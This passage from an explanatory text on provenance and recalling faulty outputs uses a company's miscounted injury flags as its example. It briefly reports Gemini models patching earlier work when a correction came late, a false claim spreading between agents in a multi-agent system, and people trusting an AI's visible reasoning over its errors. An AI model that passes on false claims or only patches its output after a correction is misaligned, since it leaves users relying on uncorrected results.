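When someone discovers that an output was wrong, other people may already have used it to produce later outputs. Recall means finding those later outputs and correcting or withdrawing them, as a car maker does with vehicles that contain a faulty part. Provenance makes this possible, but it usually links an output only to its sources. The record of the 9.25% leads back to the flags, but the flags carry no list of the reports that used them. To find those reports, the company needs to be able to search all its records for mentions of the flags.

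Suppose it finds four uses of the column.

| Use | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to call back first | Nothing, if the calls are over |
| Letters per month | Nothing, because the count doesn't depend on the flags |
| Injury share of 9.25% | Replace it with 5% |
| Safety budget | Ask the committee to reconsider |

A search through PROV's "used" statements would find all four if each activity opened the table, but one of them, the monthly count, needs no correction. A search through "wasDerivedFrom" statements would be more precise but miss any derivation that nobody recorded. It is probably better to search broadly and have people rule out the false leads, since checking the monthly count unnecessarily takes a few minutes and overlooking a budget may do far more harm.

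Gaps in the records add up quickly. If three later outputs use a faulty output, three more use each of those, and so on for four steps, then 120 outputs are affected (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). If people record 90% of the handoffs, a search finds an output four steps away only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and it finds about 83 of the 120 on average. Most of the 37 it misses are four steps away, where people are least likely to remember the connection to the original.

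Some missing records can be reconstructed from old messages. Xie and colleagues' layer can analyze the saved logs of an agent system that never used it and trace where a false claim entered and which agents adopted it. This works only if someone kept the messages, and the layer can't trace a claim into a document outside the system.

Even well-known errors can stay in circulation. The person who finds a mistake often cannot correct it, as with the academic who checked Deloitte's references. Whoever can correct it has to do the work and face the embarrassment, while readers suffer most of the harm. Readers have little reason to look again if the notice is as vague as the one about Deloitte's report. People who receive a correction may only patch what they have already built, as the Gemini models seemed to do when a clarification came late.

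### Records that get lost and labels that mislead

Outputs lose their records when people copy them, for example by taking a screenshot of an image or reading out a percentage at a meeting. C2PA (2024) described a remedy for images, in which a browser detects an invisible watermark and uses it to recover the missing credentials from online storage. A percentage in the minutes is too short to hold a watermark. The company could print a short reference beside it, such as "9.25% (record 417)", but this only helps if people copy the reference too.

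Systems also have to decide how to treat data without a history. ARM gives the highest trust level to an action with no recorded data behind it. This is reasonable if the action used no data, but an action whose inputs weren't recorded looks the same. Losing a record can therefore raise an action's trust level. Marking all such actions "unknown" would be safer, though it would interrupt more legitimate work.

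Programs can enforce a label, but human readers may overlook it or take it to mean more than it does. They can easily mistake a valid credential for a fact-check, or "L3" for a sign of good code. More detail won't necessarily help. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, people who saw the AI's steps as well as its final advice accepted more of its mistakes. Those steps weren't provenance records, but a long, orderly record could give the same impression of care.

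For human readers, a short warning about use may therefore work better than a full history, which can be linked. "About half of these flags are wrong, so don't count them" is more useful to a committee than nine PROV statements. The analyst could also rename the column from "injury" to "model flag, unchecked". That takes a few seconds, and the warning stays with the data when someone copies the column and its heading into another file.
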